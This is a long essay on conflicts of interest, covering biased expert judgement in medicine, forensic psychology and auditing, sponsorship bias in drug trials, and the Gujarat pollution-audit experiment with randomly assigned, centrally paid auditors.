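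Young doctors show the blind spot in a setting where they have a real stake. Drug companies promote their products to hospital doctors with free lunches, pens and larger gifts. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed the first- and second-year residents in a university's internal medicine programme, and 105 of the 117 replied. Sixty-one percent said that promotions and contacts with the industry did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought the same of other physicians.

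The survey didn't cover prescriptions, so it can't show which belief was wrong. But the two beliefs are hard to reconcile, since each resident is one of the other physicians the rest had in mind. The residents' principles also had little effect on their behaviour. Thirteen considered free conference lunches inappropriate and eighteen thought the same about pens, but all of them had accepted the gift they objected to.

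Better training might have made a difference. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, pointed out that 86% of these residents had been taught little or nothing in medical school about the ethics of dealing with drug companies. The case for trusting professionals depends on their training preparing them for conflicts of interest, and for most of these residents it hadn't.

Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji argue in *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest* that a person's sense of their own integrity can hide a conflict of interest from them. Their term "bounded ethicality" adapts Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason within the limits of their situation and mental powers. Here, the limits are on people's ability to see that a decision has an ethical side at all. People think of themselves as moral, so they expect to resist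 temptation; as competent, so they feel qualified to judge; and as deserving, so they feel they have earned whatever they gain. Someone who really had all three qualities would be immune to conflicts of interest, so people who believe they have them see no reason to look for one.

Chugh and colleagues cite research in which about 85% of participants rated themselves more objective than their average peer. A figure that high is hard to explain by a few very biased people lowering the average. They also cite a finding that people exaggerated their concern for the environment when the claim was vague, but were more realistic about things that someone could check, such as recycling. A person's claim to judge objectively is also vague and very hard to check. The theory of bounded ethicality is mostly an interpretation of other people's experiments, few of which involved professionals with a conflict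 of interest.

The blind spot can shrink, however. Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, asked about a thousand people to imagine everyday situations, such as a professor evaluating a job candidate whom she knows and likes. Participants who predicted another person's reactions expected more bias than those who predicted their own. The difference faded in a later study, in which participants made both predictions side by side. A professional could do the same by asking what she would expect of a colleague in her position. That might get her to admit that she is probably biased, though she still wouldn't know by how much.

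### Whether they can correct for it

Forensic psychologists assess defendants and offenders for the courts. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes surveys in which they named will power and introspection as possible remedies for bias. Introspection fails to detect the bias in the first place. Will power could help, but only if the expert knows which way her judgement leans and how far.

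An unusually realistic experiment tested how well such experts do. Some American states can confine sex offenders after their prison sentences end if a court finds them too dangerous to release. Each side may hire an expert to assess the offender, and researchers had noticed that the experts' scores tended to favour the side that hired them. But lawyers might have been choosing experts who already leaned their way. To rule this out, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) assigned the experts to sides in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*

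Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an experiment in which researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard assessment tools, on condition that they come back a few weeks later to score case files for $100 each. Of the 118 who signed up, from 15 states, 108 returned. A lawyer met each of them for about 15 minutes and said that a large legal case was under way. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. The case did not exist, but only four of the experts guessed this. They all scored the same three main files.

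One of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), requires the expert to rate an offender's personality traits, and courts often treat a score of 30 or more as a danger sign. The other, the Static-99R, estimates the risk of reoffending by a more standardised method. On the PCL-R, the prosecution's experts scored the offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts. The researchers then compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, since a court would typically hear one of each. In 29% of these pairings, the prosecution's expert scored more than six points higher. Ordinary disagreement should produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3% of pairings.

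The largest difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average expert on the prosecution's side scored the offender higher than about 80% of the experts on the other side did. The gap did not depend on an expert's experience, specialty or attitude to sex offenders.

The experts had recent training and a professional code that required objectivity, and no fee depended on the scores they gave. Their integrity did not prevent a gap between the two groups' scores. It may have narrowed the gap, but the experiment couldn't test that. The figures are averages, so some of the experts may not have been biased at all.

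A few experts may have slanted their scores on purpose. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on a law professors' blog, distinguishes the "hired gun" from the expert who unconsciously tries to be a good team member, and suggests that the study mostly found the second kind. Murrie agrees, saying in Medical Xpress' *Bias in the courtroom* (2013) that most people in the field really do try to be objective.

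The experts reacted to the results much as the medical residents had. The researchers sent the participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias. Public-sector experts named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones.

The Static-99R produced smaller gaps than the PCL-R. The same experts were less biased when the tool left less to their judgment, so the choice of tool may matter more than how hard an expert tries to be impartial.

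Structured methods of reasoning have a poorer record. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people with knowledge of legal psychology an ambiguous file about a child's allegation of sexual abuse. Each participant had first received a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Half then used a method designed for intelligence analysts. They listed the evidence, marked whether each item fitted each of three explanations, and deleted items that fitted all three equally well. They were to prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it.

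The method made no significant difference. Whether or not they used it, participants working for the defence gave more emphasis to evidence that undermined the allegation than participants working for the victim's lawyer did. But the effect of having a side was weak in this study. It was only just statistically significant for the choice of evidence, and not significant for the participants' ratings of the allegation itself. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier research teams that both used one set of letters to try to create a bias. One team succeeded but could not remove the bias by telling people to consider both sides, and the other could not produce it.

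Having a side doesn't always bias an expert, and some remedies work in some settings. Litigants in Babcock's experiments settled far more often after writing down the weaknesses in their own case. But a conscientious expert has no dependable way to know whether she is biased this time, or whether a remedy has worked.

### A series of small accommodations

Murrie's experts had spent only a short time with their side. An auditor may work with the same client for years, and Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think that integrity can gradually wear away without the auditor deciding to be dishonest, a process they call moral seduction.

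They describe how an auditor might gradually be drawn into a cover-up. In the first year, a client uses an accounting practice that is barely within the rules, and the auditor does not insist on a change. In the second year, the client goes slightly beyond the rules. If she objected, she would have to explain why she accepted nearly identical accounts the year before, so she lets it pass. In the third year, the accounts clearly break the rules. She approves them because refusing would expose her two earlier decisions, and she hopes the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year, she and the client are covering up what they have done.

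Each year the auditor compares the accounts with those she accepted the year before, and the difference is small. Someone who checked the fourth year's accounts against the rulebook alone would see at once how far they had moved from it.

Other features of the work make each step easier. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite evidence that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor's job is to approve or reject what the client has prepared. Refusing also means a certain and immediate loss of income and of goodwill from people she sees every day. If she approves, the penalty may come years later or not at all, and people choosing between a certain loss and a gamble on a larger one tend to gamble.

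An accounting firm has a lot to lose from a scandal, but the partner in charge of one client may have more to lose if that client leaves, which weakens the argument that concern for reputation keeps auditors honest. It also matters whose good opinion a professional wants. When people have to justify a judgement to someone whose views they know, they tend to shift towards those views. They become more self-critical when they answer to someone whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they can't guess. Arthur Andersen had an internal group of such experts to uphold its standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's advice about Enron, the energy company whose bankruptcy brought Andersen down.

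Moore, Tetlock and colleagues offer the four-year sequence as a hypothesis that explains part of how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, but they do not trace it through Andersen's records. Madison said that interest will bias a person's judgement and may corrupt their integrity. If the hypothesis is right, the sequence shows how the first leads to the second. It also means that an auditor's integrity would do the most good in the first year, when hardly anything seems to be at stake and she has little reason to call on it.

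### When professional norms help

Professional norms can reduce bias in advice under some conditions. In experiments published in 2019, Sunita Sah, a psychologist at Cornell University, found that requiring advisers to tell clients about a conflict of interest could make their advice less biased where the accepted norm was to put the client first, apparently because it reminded them of the norm. Such a norm gives advisers with integrity a definite rule. "Recommend what you would choose if you were the client" is easier to follow than "be objective", and it applies at the moment of giving advice.

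Sah has also argued, in a 2022 article on what she calls the professionalism paradox, that a strong sense of one's own professionalism can make a person more susceptible to influence. People who think of professionalism as a quality they already have trust themselves to resist influence, so they accept gifts or consulting contracts without taking precautions. Those who see it as a set of habits, including staying out of compromising situations, are better protected. If she is right, it isn't enough to ask whether members of a profession care about integrity, since the residents who disapproved of free pens cared at least a little and still took them.

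Norms can also affect who does the judging. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whom they would work for in a capital case. Two thirds would work for any of the prosecution, the defence and the court, and a fifth would refuse all three. None would work only for the prosecution, but 9% would work only for the defence, or only for the defence and the court. This 9% opposed the death penalty most strongly, and those who refused everyone opposed it more than those who accepted everyone.

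Psychologists who decline, on grounds of conscience, to work for prosecutors in death penalty cases are acting with integrity. But their choices leave prosecutors with experts who are more favourable to the death penalty than the profession as a whole. The court therefore hears a skewed selection of opinion, even if every expert acts honourably.

### The objection that nobody has shown harm

Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist and national correspondent of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued in a series of articles there in 2015 that critics of doctors' ties to industry often presumed bias and then treated that presumption as evidence of harm to patients. She thought that famous scandals and moral disgust had shaped the rules on these ties more than data had, and that the resulting stigma could discourage collaborations that lead to better treatments.

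Three former senior editors of the same journal, Robert Steinbrook, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, replied in the *BMJ* that people expect judges to withdraw from cases in which they have a financial interest. They saw no reason why the same expectation should insult doctors. This answers the complaint about stigma, because a rule that applies to everyone is not an accusation against anyone, but it doesn't answer the question about evidence. A court loses little when one judge replaces another, while medicine may lose a good deal when a leading researcher stops working with a company.

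Industry lobbyists and the heads of the largest accounting firms had raised a similar objection at the SEC's hearings in 2000, saying there was no evidence that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues reply that proving this for one audit is almost as hard as proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer. Those who demand such proof also assume that bias is deliberate. If it is unconscious, nobody had a corrupt intention to write down, so investigators will find no incriminating memo.

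The comparison with smoking is a good one. Scientists can't usually say why one smoker fell ill, but they know that smoking causes cancer because they have compared very large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. By the same reasoning, critics of a conflict of interest need comparisons of this kind too. For consulting fees, the results were mixed when Moore, Tetlock and colleagues wrote, and they acknowledge that the studies that found bias are controversial.

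Rosenbaum is therefore right that evidence of biased judgement isn't yet evidence of harm. Even Murrie's experiment doesn't establish harm. Six points on the PCL-R can put an offender on the other side of the usual threshold, but a court also hears much other evidence, and Pacific Standard notes that nobody knows how much these biases change the outcome of real cases. Her objection is strongest where a safeguard would be hard to provide and someone would catch a mistake anyway, and much weaker where the safeguard is easy to provide and the people affected cannot check the verdict.

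### What integrity is good for

Integrity prevents a lot of lying, and any system of expert judgement needs it, but an honest expert still has to choose which true things to say. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a comparison of how experts prefer to report an offender's score. Defence experts were more likely to favour giving the five-year reoffending rate, which is lower, along with the uncertainty in the estimate, while prosecution experts were more likely to favour the ten-year rate. The study compared existing groups, so the experts may have chosen a side that suited their views. Either way, a judge who heard from only one of them would get a misleading impression, even if every figure was accurate.

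Integrity also gives people a reason to accept restrictions on themselves. More than two thirds of the residents surveyed by Steinman and colleagues agreed that hospitals may set rules about dealings with drug companies. Most of them denied that the companies influenced them, but nearly all thought their colleagues were biased. A doctor who believes she is unbiased can still support such a rule if she wants patients to get the right drug and thinks her colleagues are biased.

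Some of Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's advisers even paid to have the commission hidden until they had seen the evidence. They were protecting their judgement in advance, which is more reliable than trying to correct it afterwards. Forensic laboratories could protect their examiners in the same way at little cost. *Biased and Biasing* notes that over 40% of formal requests for a forensic examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record, which a fingerprint examiner does not need to know. An examiner who cares about getting the answer right should be glad to have that information removed.

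But even more advisers paid to see the commission first, and seeing it first biased their advice. The people who most need a voluntary safeguard are likely to turn it down.

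## How funders shape the evidence before anyone judges it

A disinterested judge still needs evidence, and she rarely gathers it herself. For example, the company that makes a drug often runs or pays for the drug's trials. If the company also decides what to test and what to report, even an impartial judge may reach the verdict the company wants.

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of funded research to favour its funder more often than other research on the same question does. Most of the evidence for it comes from medicine, where researchers can compare thousands of similar trials. According to Medical Xpress (2017), a sponsor can influence how researchers frame the question, design the study, carry it out, analyse the data, select results for publication and "spin" the conclusions. Most of these influences can mislead a reader even if every number in the article is correct.

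### A truthful prosecutor and a rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much an interested party can achieve without lying or hiding anything. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while the judge wants the right verdict and convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

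The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30% of defendants with a perfect test. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The table shows what happens to 100 defendants.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the defendant | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Test clears the defendant | 0 | 40 | 40 |

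Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, which just meets the judge's standard, so she convicts all 60.

Her reasoning is sound. The laws of probability require only that her beliefs after the test average out to the 30% she started with. They do, because she thinks guilt is 50% likely for 60 defendants and impossible for the other 40. She convicts at 50% just as she would at 100%, and the prosecutor exploits this by giving her only as much certainty as she needs to convict.

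The prosecutor's test does not make the judge more accurate. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants and wrong about the 30 guilty ones. With the test, she is right about all 30 guilty defendants and 40 of the innocent ones, which is again 70 out of 100, but she now convicts the other 30 innocent defendants.

The prosecutor needs to know a lot to get this result. If he flagged half of the innocent defendants, only 46% of the flagged group would be guilty, and the judge would acquit them all. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies the harder case where the prosecutor doesn't know what share of defendants are guilty.

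A stricter judge also limits how many convictions the prosecutor can get. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 90%, he could get at most 33% of defendants convicted, because the 30 guilty people out of 100 can't make up 90% of a group larger than 33.

In other ways, the judge's task is easier in the example than in real life. She knows how the prosecutor designed the test, and he can't conceal the result. People who read about a drug trial often have neither advantage. Kamenica and Gentzkow also apply their model to lobbying groups that fund studies to influence a well-meaning politician.

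### Choosing what to study and what to measure

A funder first chooses the question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of research projects sponsored by the food industry. Forty percent concerned lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health, and 10% concerned highly processed food. Inactivity is bad for people, so all of these projects may have been sound. But someone who relied on them would learn much more about exercise than about processed food. The percentages are only suggestive, because they don't show what other funders would have chosen. Any company that funds research on its own products, including an AI company, can influence the choice of question in this way.

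The next choice is what to compare the product with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* also cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or the same drug at a different dose. A placebo trial can show that a drug works, which regulators need to know, but not whether it works better than the one a doctor already prescribes.

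Even a trial against a rival drug can be unfair if the rival's dose is wrong. Too low a dose makes the rival look ineffective, and too high a dose causes more side effects.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. In the 1970s, cardiologists knew that irregular heartbeats often came before fatal heart problems, and many hoped that suppressing the irregular beats with drugs would save lives. According to Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), a trial could show in days or weeks that a drug suppressed irregular beats, while a trial of survival would take years and cost far more. During the early 1980s, drug companies kept funding trials that measured heartbeats, which gradually became the standard method.

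The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) finally measured deaths. It randomly assigned about 1,500 heart attack survivors to a placebo or one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide. Wiki Journal Club reports that over an average of ten months, 8.3% of those on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on the placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early. The earlier trials may have measured heartbeats accurately, but suppressing irregular beats didn't keep patients alive.

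### What the regulator saw and what the journals published

Journal readers usually can't tell whether researchers changed their analysis after seeing the data, or how many other trials were never published. Drug approval in the United States makes it possible to check. Companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application. They must specify their methods in advance, and later submit the results of those methods along with the raw data.

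In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used these files to check what journals had published. They looked for articles about 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
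| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read all of these articles would have seen 51 trials, 94% of them positive, whereas the FDA saw 74 trials and judged 51% of them positive.

In 11 of the trials, the drug failed on the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, but the article highlighted a different, positive result. Nine of those articles left out the original outcome.

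The drugs also looked stronger in the journals. Turner and colleagues measured the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations, so that they could compare trials that used different scales. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The journal figure was higher for all 12 drugs, by between 11% and 69%.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had withheld the negative trials or journal editors had rejected them, and they did not show that antidepressants are useless. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* later combined 522 published and unpublished trials and found that all 21 drugs worked better than a placebo, though mostly by a modest amount. Doctors who trusted the journals were therefore right that the drugs worked but too optimistic about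 how well.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer drugs. The FDA had judged half of the trials positive, and journals reported all of those as positive. Journals accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs by the follow-up's slightly different count. They exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs, and the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

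The improvement was uneven. Turner and colleagues found no such bias for the two newest drugs. But for another, vilazodone, the FDA had judged five of seven trials negative, and only the two positive ones appeared in journals.

Desvenlafaxine, the fourth drug, shows how much a change of analysis can matter. Two trials of it had each failed to show a benefit. An article then combined them, using a statistical model to account for patients who had dropped out, while the main method in the FDA's files treated a patient's last score before leaving as their final score. The article's combined result was statistically significant, but the result was not significant when Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the results in the FDA's files.

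Many statisticians prefer the kind of model the article used, so a reader who didn't know the original plan would have had little reason to object. The article did report that each trial had failed on its own, but only on the fifth page of its results section.

New rules probably explain part of the improvement. Medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law required registration for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major role, but say lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway. They also note that the government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law.

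### Who writes the summary

Most people who need to know whether something is harmful read a review instead of the original studies, and the reviewer decides which studies deserve attention.

In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had up to twice the lung cancer risk of women married to non-smokers. Hong and Bero's *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* describes how the industry tried to refute him by producing a "credible alternative study". A chapter from the European Environment Agency concludes that the industry's main aim was to create controversy about the risks. The industry did not need to prove that passive smoking was safe to do this.

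In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking that had appeared between 1980 and 1995. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* describes the affiliated reviews as 88 times more likely to reach this conclusion. That number is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. The affiliated reviews were about seven times as likely to find no harm.

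Very few of the reviewers had searched the literature systematically, so most could choose which studies to discuss. Three quarters of the articles didn't disclose their funding, so readers usually had no warning of a possible conflict of interest.

The evidence is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups of authors could draw on the same published research. Barnes and Bero's figures can't show whether the industry changed its authors' minds or looked for authors who already doubted the danger, but readers would be misled in both cases.

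### Why quality checks miss the bias

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has estimated the size of sponsorship bias across medicine. Its review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The 2017 edition of the review, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, was still the latest in August 2026, but its search for papers ended in 2015.

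Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The evidence on harms came from only four papers and was too uncertain to show much.

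Lundh and colleagues then asked whether the sponsored studies were of lower quality. They compared standard measures of quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, kept track of them and reported all the outcomes. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others, except that they were better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment. Differences in measured quality therefore don't explain the gap.

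Quality checks mostly assess how well a trial answers its own question, so they can miss an advantage the sponsor gained by choosing that question. A company can run an excellent trial of its drug against a placebo when doctors need a comparison with a rival drug. The prosecutor's test would also pass a quality check, since it does exactly what he tells the judge it does. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who review research on harmful industries, warns that applying the usual guidance unchanged may lead to misleading conclusions.

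One difference inside the articles was that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies. This matters because busy readers may read only the conclusion.

Researchers who look for sponsorship bias do not always find it. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgery. Five found a link between sponsorship and positive results, and six did not. Most of these studies used samples chosen fairly arbitrarily, so neither result is very reliable.

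The bias also appears in nutrition research. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed funding or no industry funding.

### A biased field without a biased researcher

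Holman and Bruner argue that a company can bias a whole field by choosing whom to fund, even if money never changes any scientist's mind. They call this industrial selection. They are responding to three industry scientists, whom they quote as calling the suspicion of bias "completely irrational" because industry scientists have the same education, mentors and ethics as scientists elsewhere.

The main example is drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who first proposed suppressing these beats, warned in 1979 that the drugs might threaten patients' survival and that most patients needed no treatment. His group judged drugs by whether patients lived, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, two researchers who were more enthusiastic about the drugs, judged them by whether they suppressed the irregular beats.

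Drug companies preferred to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept the views he had held before he worked with industry, and companies arranged for him to chair a conference on how the FDA should evaluate such drugs. Industry-funded researchers published a great deal, which led to invitations to write textbooks and advise the FDA. They could truthfully say that the money hadn't changed their opinions.

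Holman and Bruner then built a computer model to check that selection could bias a field on its own. Twenty simulated researchers choose between a drug that succeeds 45% of the time and no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. In each round, they run experiments on whichever option they think is better, then update their beliefs rationally using their own results and those of colleagues in contact with them.

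Researchers use different methods, so they don't all measure the same success rate for the same option. A researcher who counts suppressed heartbeats as success, for example, will overrate the drug. Occasionally someone leaves the field, and a newcomer learns the methods of an existing researcher. Researchers who run more experiments are more likely to train the newcomer.

A company can pay for extra experiments by researchers whose methods make its drug look better than it is. These researchers then produce more data, which influences their colleagues, and train more newcomers, so their methods spread even though the company doesn't directly change anyone's methods or beliefs. The more the company spends, the less likely the field is to settle on the better option. If all researchers use the same methods, the money has no effect because the company can't choose whom to fund based on their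 methods.

Public funding can make this worse. When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive researchers, much of its money went to researchers the company had already made productive, and the field became less reliable. The field became much more reliable if the agency ignored company-funded experiments when choosing whom to fund.

The model shows that selection can bias an honest field, but not how often it does. Its simulated researchers also never question one another's methods. Real cardiologists eventually did, and many researchers with industry funding played leading roles in CAST. By then, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people and perhaps many more, according to an estimate Holman and Bruner cite. Holman and Bruner acknowledge that the researchers also had conflicts of interest, so selection may not have been the only cause.

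Some forensic psychologists skew the evidence in a similar way by refusing to work for prosecutors in death penalty cases, though here the experts choose which side to work for.

### The defence of industry funding

The drug and device industry funds six times as many clinical trials as the US federal government, according to Devji and Busse (2017) in *Cochrane in CORR*. Defenders of industry funding argue that it pays for research nobody else would do, and public money could not easily replace it. But the figure doesn't show that any particular trial would have gone unfunded, and it means that companies choose most of the questions. Companies have good reason to avoid some trials, such as CAST, which the US government paid for.

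Defenders can also say that company trials are often technically good, and Cochrane's comparison supports this. Companies have money, experience and a regulator to satisfy. But good technique doesn't protect readers from sponsors' influence over publication. Devji and Busse report that academic researchers commonly sign publication agreements that let sponsors limit their independence.

The hardest argument to answer is that sponsored research may be more favourable because the products are better. A company tests drugs in the laboratory and in small trials, and drops those that do badly before paying for large trials. Its large trials should therefore succeed more often than a public body's trials of an old drug for a new purpose. Cochrane's comparison can't rule this out, because the sponsored studies and the others didn't always test the same products or ask the same questions. Its conclusion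 that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results is too strong.

The antidepressant studies avoid this problem because they compare journal articles with the FDA's files on the same trials, so the quality of the drugs can't explain why the journals were more favourable. But the studies didn't include independent trials for comparison, and researchers without company money also leave disappointing results unpublished. The studies therefore show that the published evidence was biased in the drugs' favour, but they don't show how much of the bias came from the sponsors.

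Trials that compare two companies' drugs directly make a funder's influence easier to detect. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues examined such trials of newer schizophrenia drugs and found that 90% of the company-sponsored ones favoured the sponsor's drug. Some trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions about which was better, depending on which company had paid. The quality of the drugs can't explain this disagreement, because it doesn't depend on who pays for the trial.

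The FDA's files support the defenders in one way. Although companies paid for the antidepressant trials, the FDA got a much more accurate picture than the journals' readers did, because it had the original plans and the raw data. Company money may therefore do less damage when someone else can hold the company to its plan and see all the results. But this doesn't help if the plan measures the wrong thing, as happened when the FDA approved encainide and flecainide because they suppressed irregular heartbeats.

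## What happens when the assessed party chooses and pays the assessor

In a client-pays arrangement, the party being assessed chooses the assessor and pays the bill. Companies hire auditors for their accounts, borrowers hire agencies to rate their bonds, and AI companies pay some of the outside evaluators who test their systems. Many of these assessors compete for clients, whereas a drug company that dislikes the FDA's verdict can't seek US approval from another agency.

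It seems fair for the client to pay for the assessment, since it has the product and the documents and profits from a good verdict. Few others want to pay, because anyone can use a published rating without paying and each investor would rather someone else covered the cost. But the assessor's income then depends on a client who wants a particular answer.

### Pressures on a hired assessor

An assessor who wants repeat business has a reason to please the client. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997) describes how accounting firms often accepted a loss on a new client's audit for the first year or two to win the business. Such a firm needs to keep the client for several years to recover the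 loss.

The pressure grows if the assessor also sells the client other services. Phar-Mor, an American chain of discount drugstores, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1992 after a fraud that had overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years. A jury found its former auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, liable to a group of investors who had sued. The investors argued that the partner in charge of the audit was eager for business because his firm had denied him extra profit-sharing in 1988 for selling too few of its services, and that the next year he began selling services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. The incentive to sell other services was common. According to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, services other than auditing brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70% of their profits by 1999.

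A client can also try several assessors and use only the verdict that suits it. This practice, called assessor shopping, works even if every assessor is honest. Suppose three assessors each pass an unsafe product 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 unsafe products whose makers keep trying until they get a pass or run out of assessors.

| | Products assessed | Passes | Failures |
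|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Second assessor | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| Third assessor | 640 | 128 | 512 |

In total, 488 of the 1,000 products (49%) get a pass, because the chance that all three assessors fail a product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Yet the assessors have become no more lenient. They gave 2,440 verdicts, of which 488 were passes, which is still 20%. Someone who inspected each assessor's files would find nothing unusual, because the bias comes from the clients, who show the public only the passes. Drug companies' unpublished trials misled doctors in much the same way.

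Shopping around helps the client less if the assessors tend to make the same mistakes. If all three used the same faulty test, a product that failed once would fail every time, and the pass rate would stay at 20%. In practice, some assessors are more lenient than others, and clients who know this will go to the lenient ones first. The lenient assessors then grow and the strict ones lose work, so a market can become more lenient without any assessor lowering its standards.

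### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Outsiders rarely know what an honest assessor would have said, so they can't easily measure how much these pressures distort real verdicts. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) solved this problem by studying pollution, which a second person can remeasure a few days later.

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered the plants most likely to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited in three different seasons, sampled the plant's waste water and boiler gases, and reported the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

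The court had anticipated the conflict of interest. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. The regulator also had power over the plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them.

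The plants, the auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and began in 2009. About half of them, chosen at random, had to follow new rules for two years, and the rest carried on as before. The new rules made four changes:

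- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant. This covered the cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

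Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants that were still under the old rules. The auditors of those plants did not expect the re-checks, so the comparison shows how they normally behaved.

### What the auditors had been reporting

The clearest results concern fine particles in the gas from plants' boilers, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it.

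Auditors who gave false readings tended to report a figure slightly below the limit, presumably because it would attract less attention than a violation and cost less than a real measurement. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

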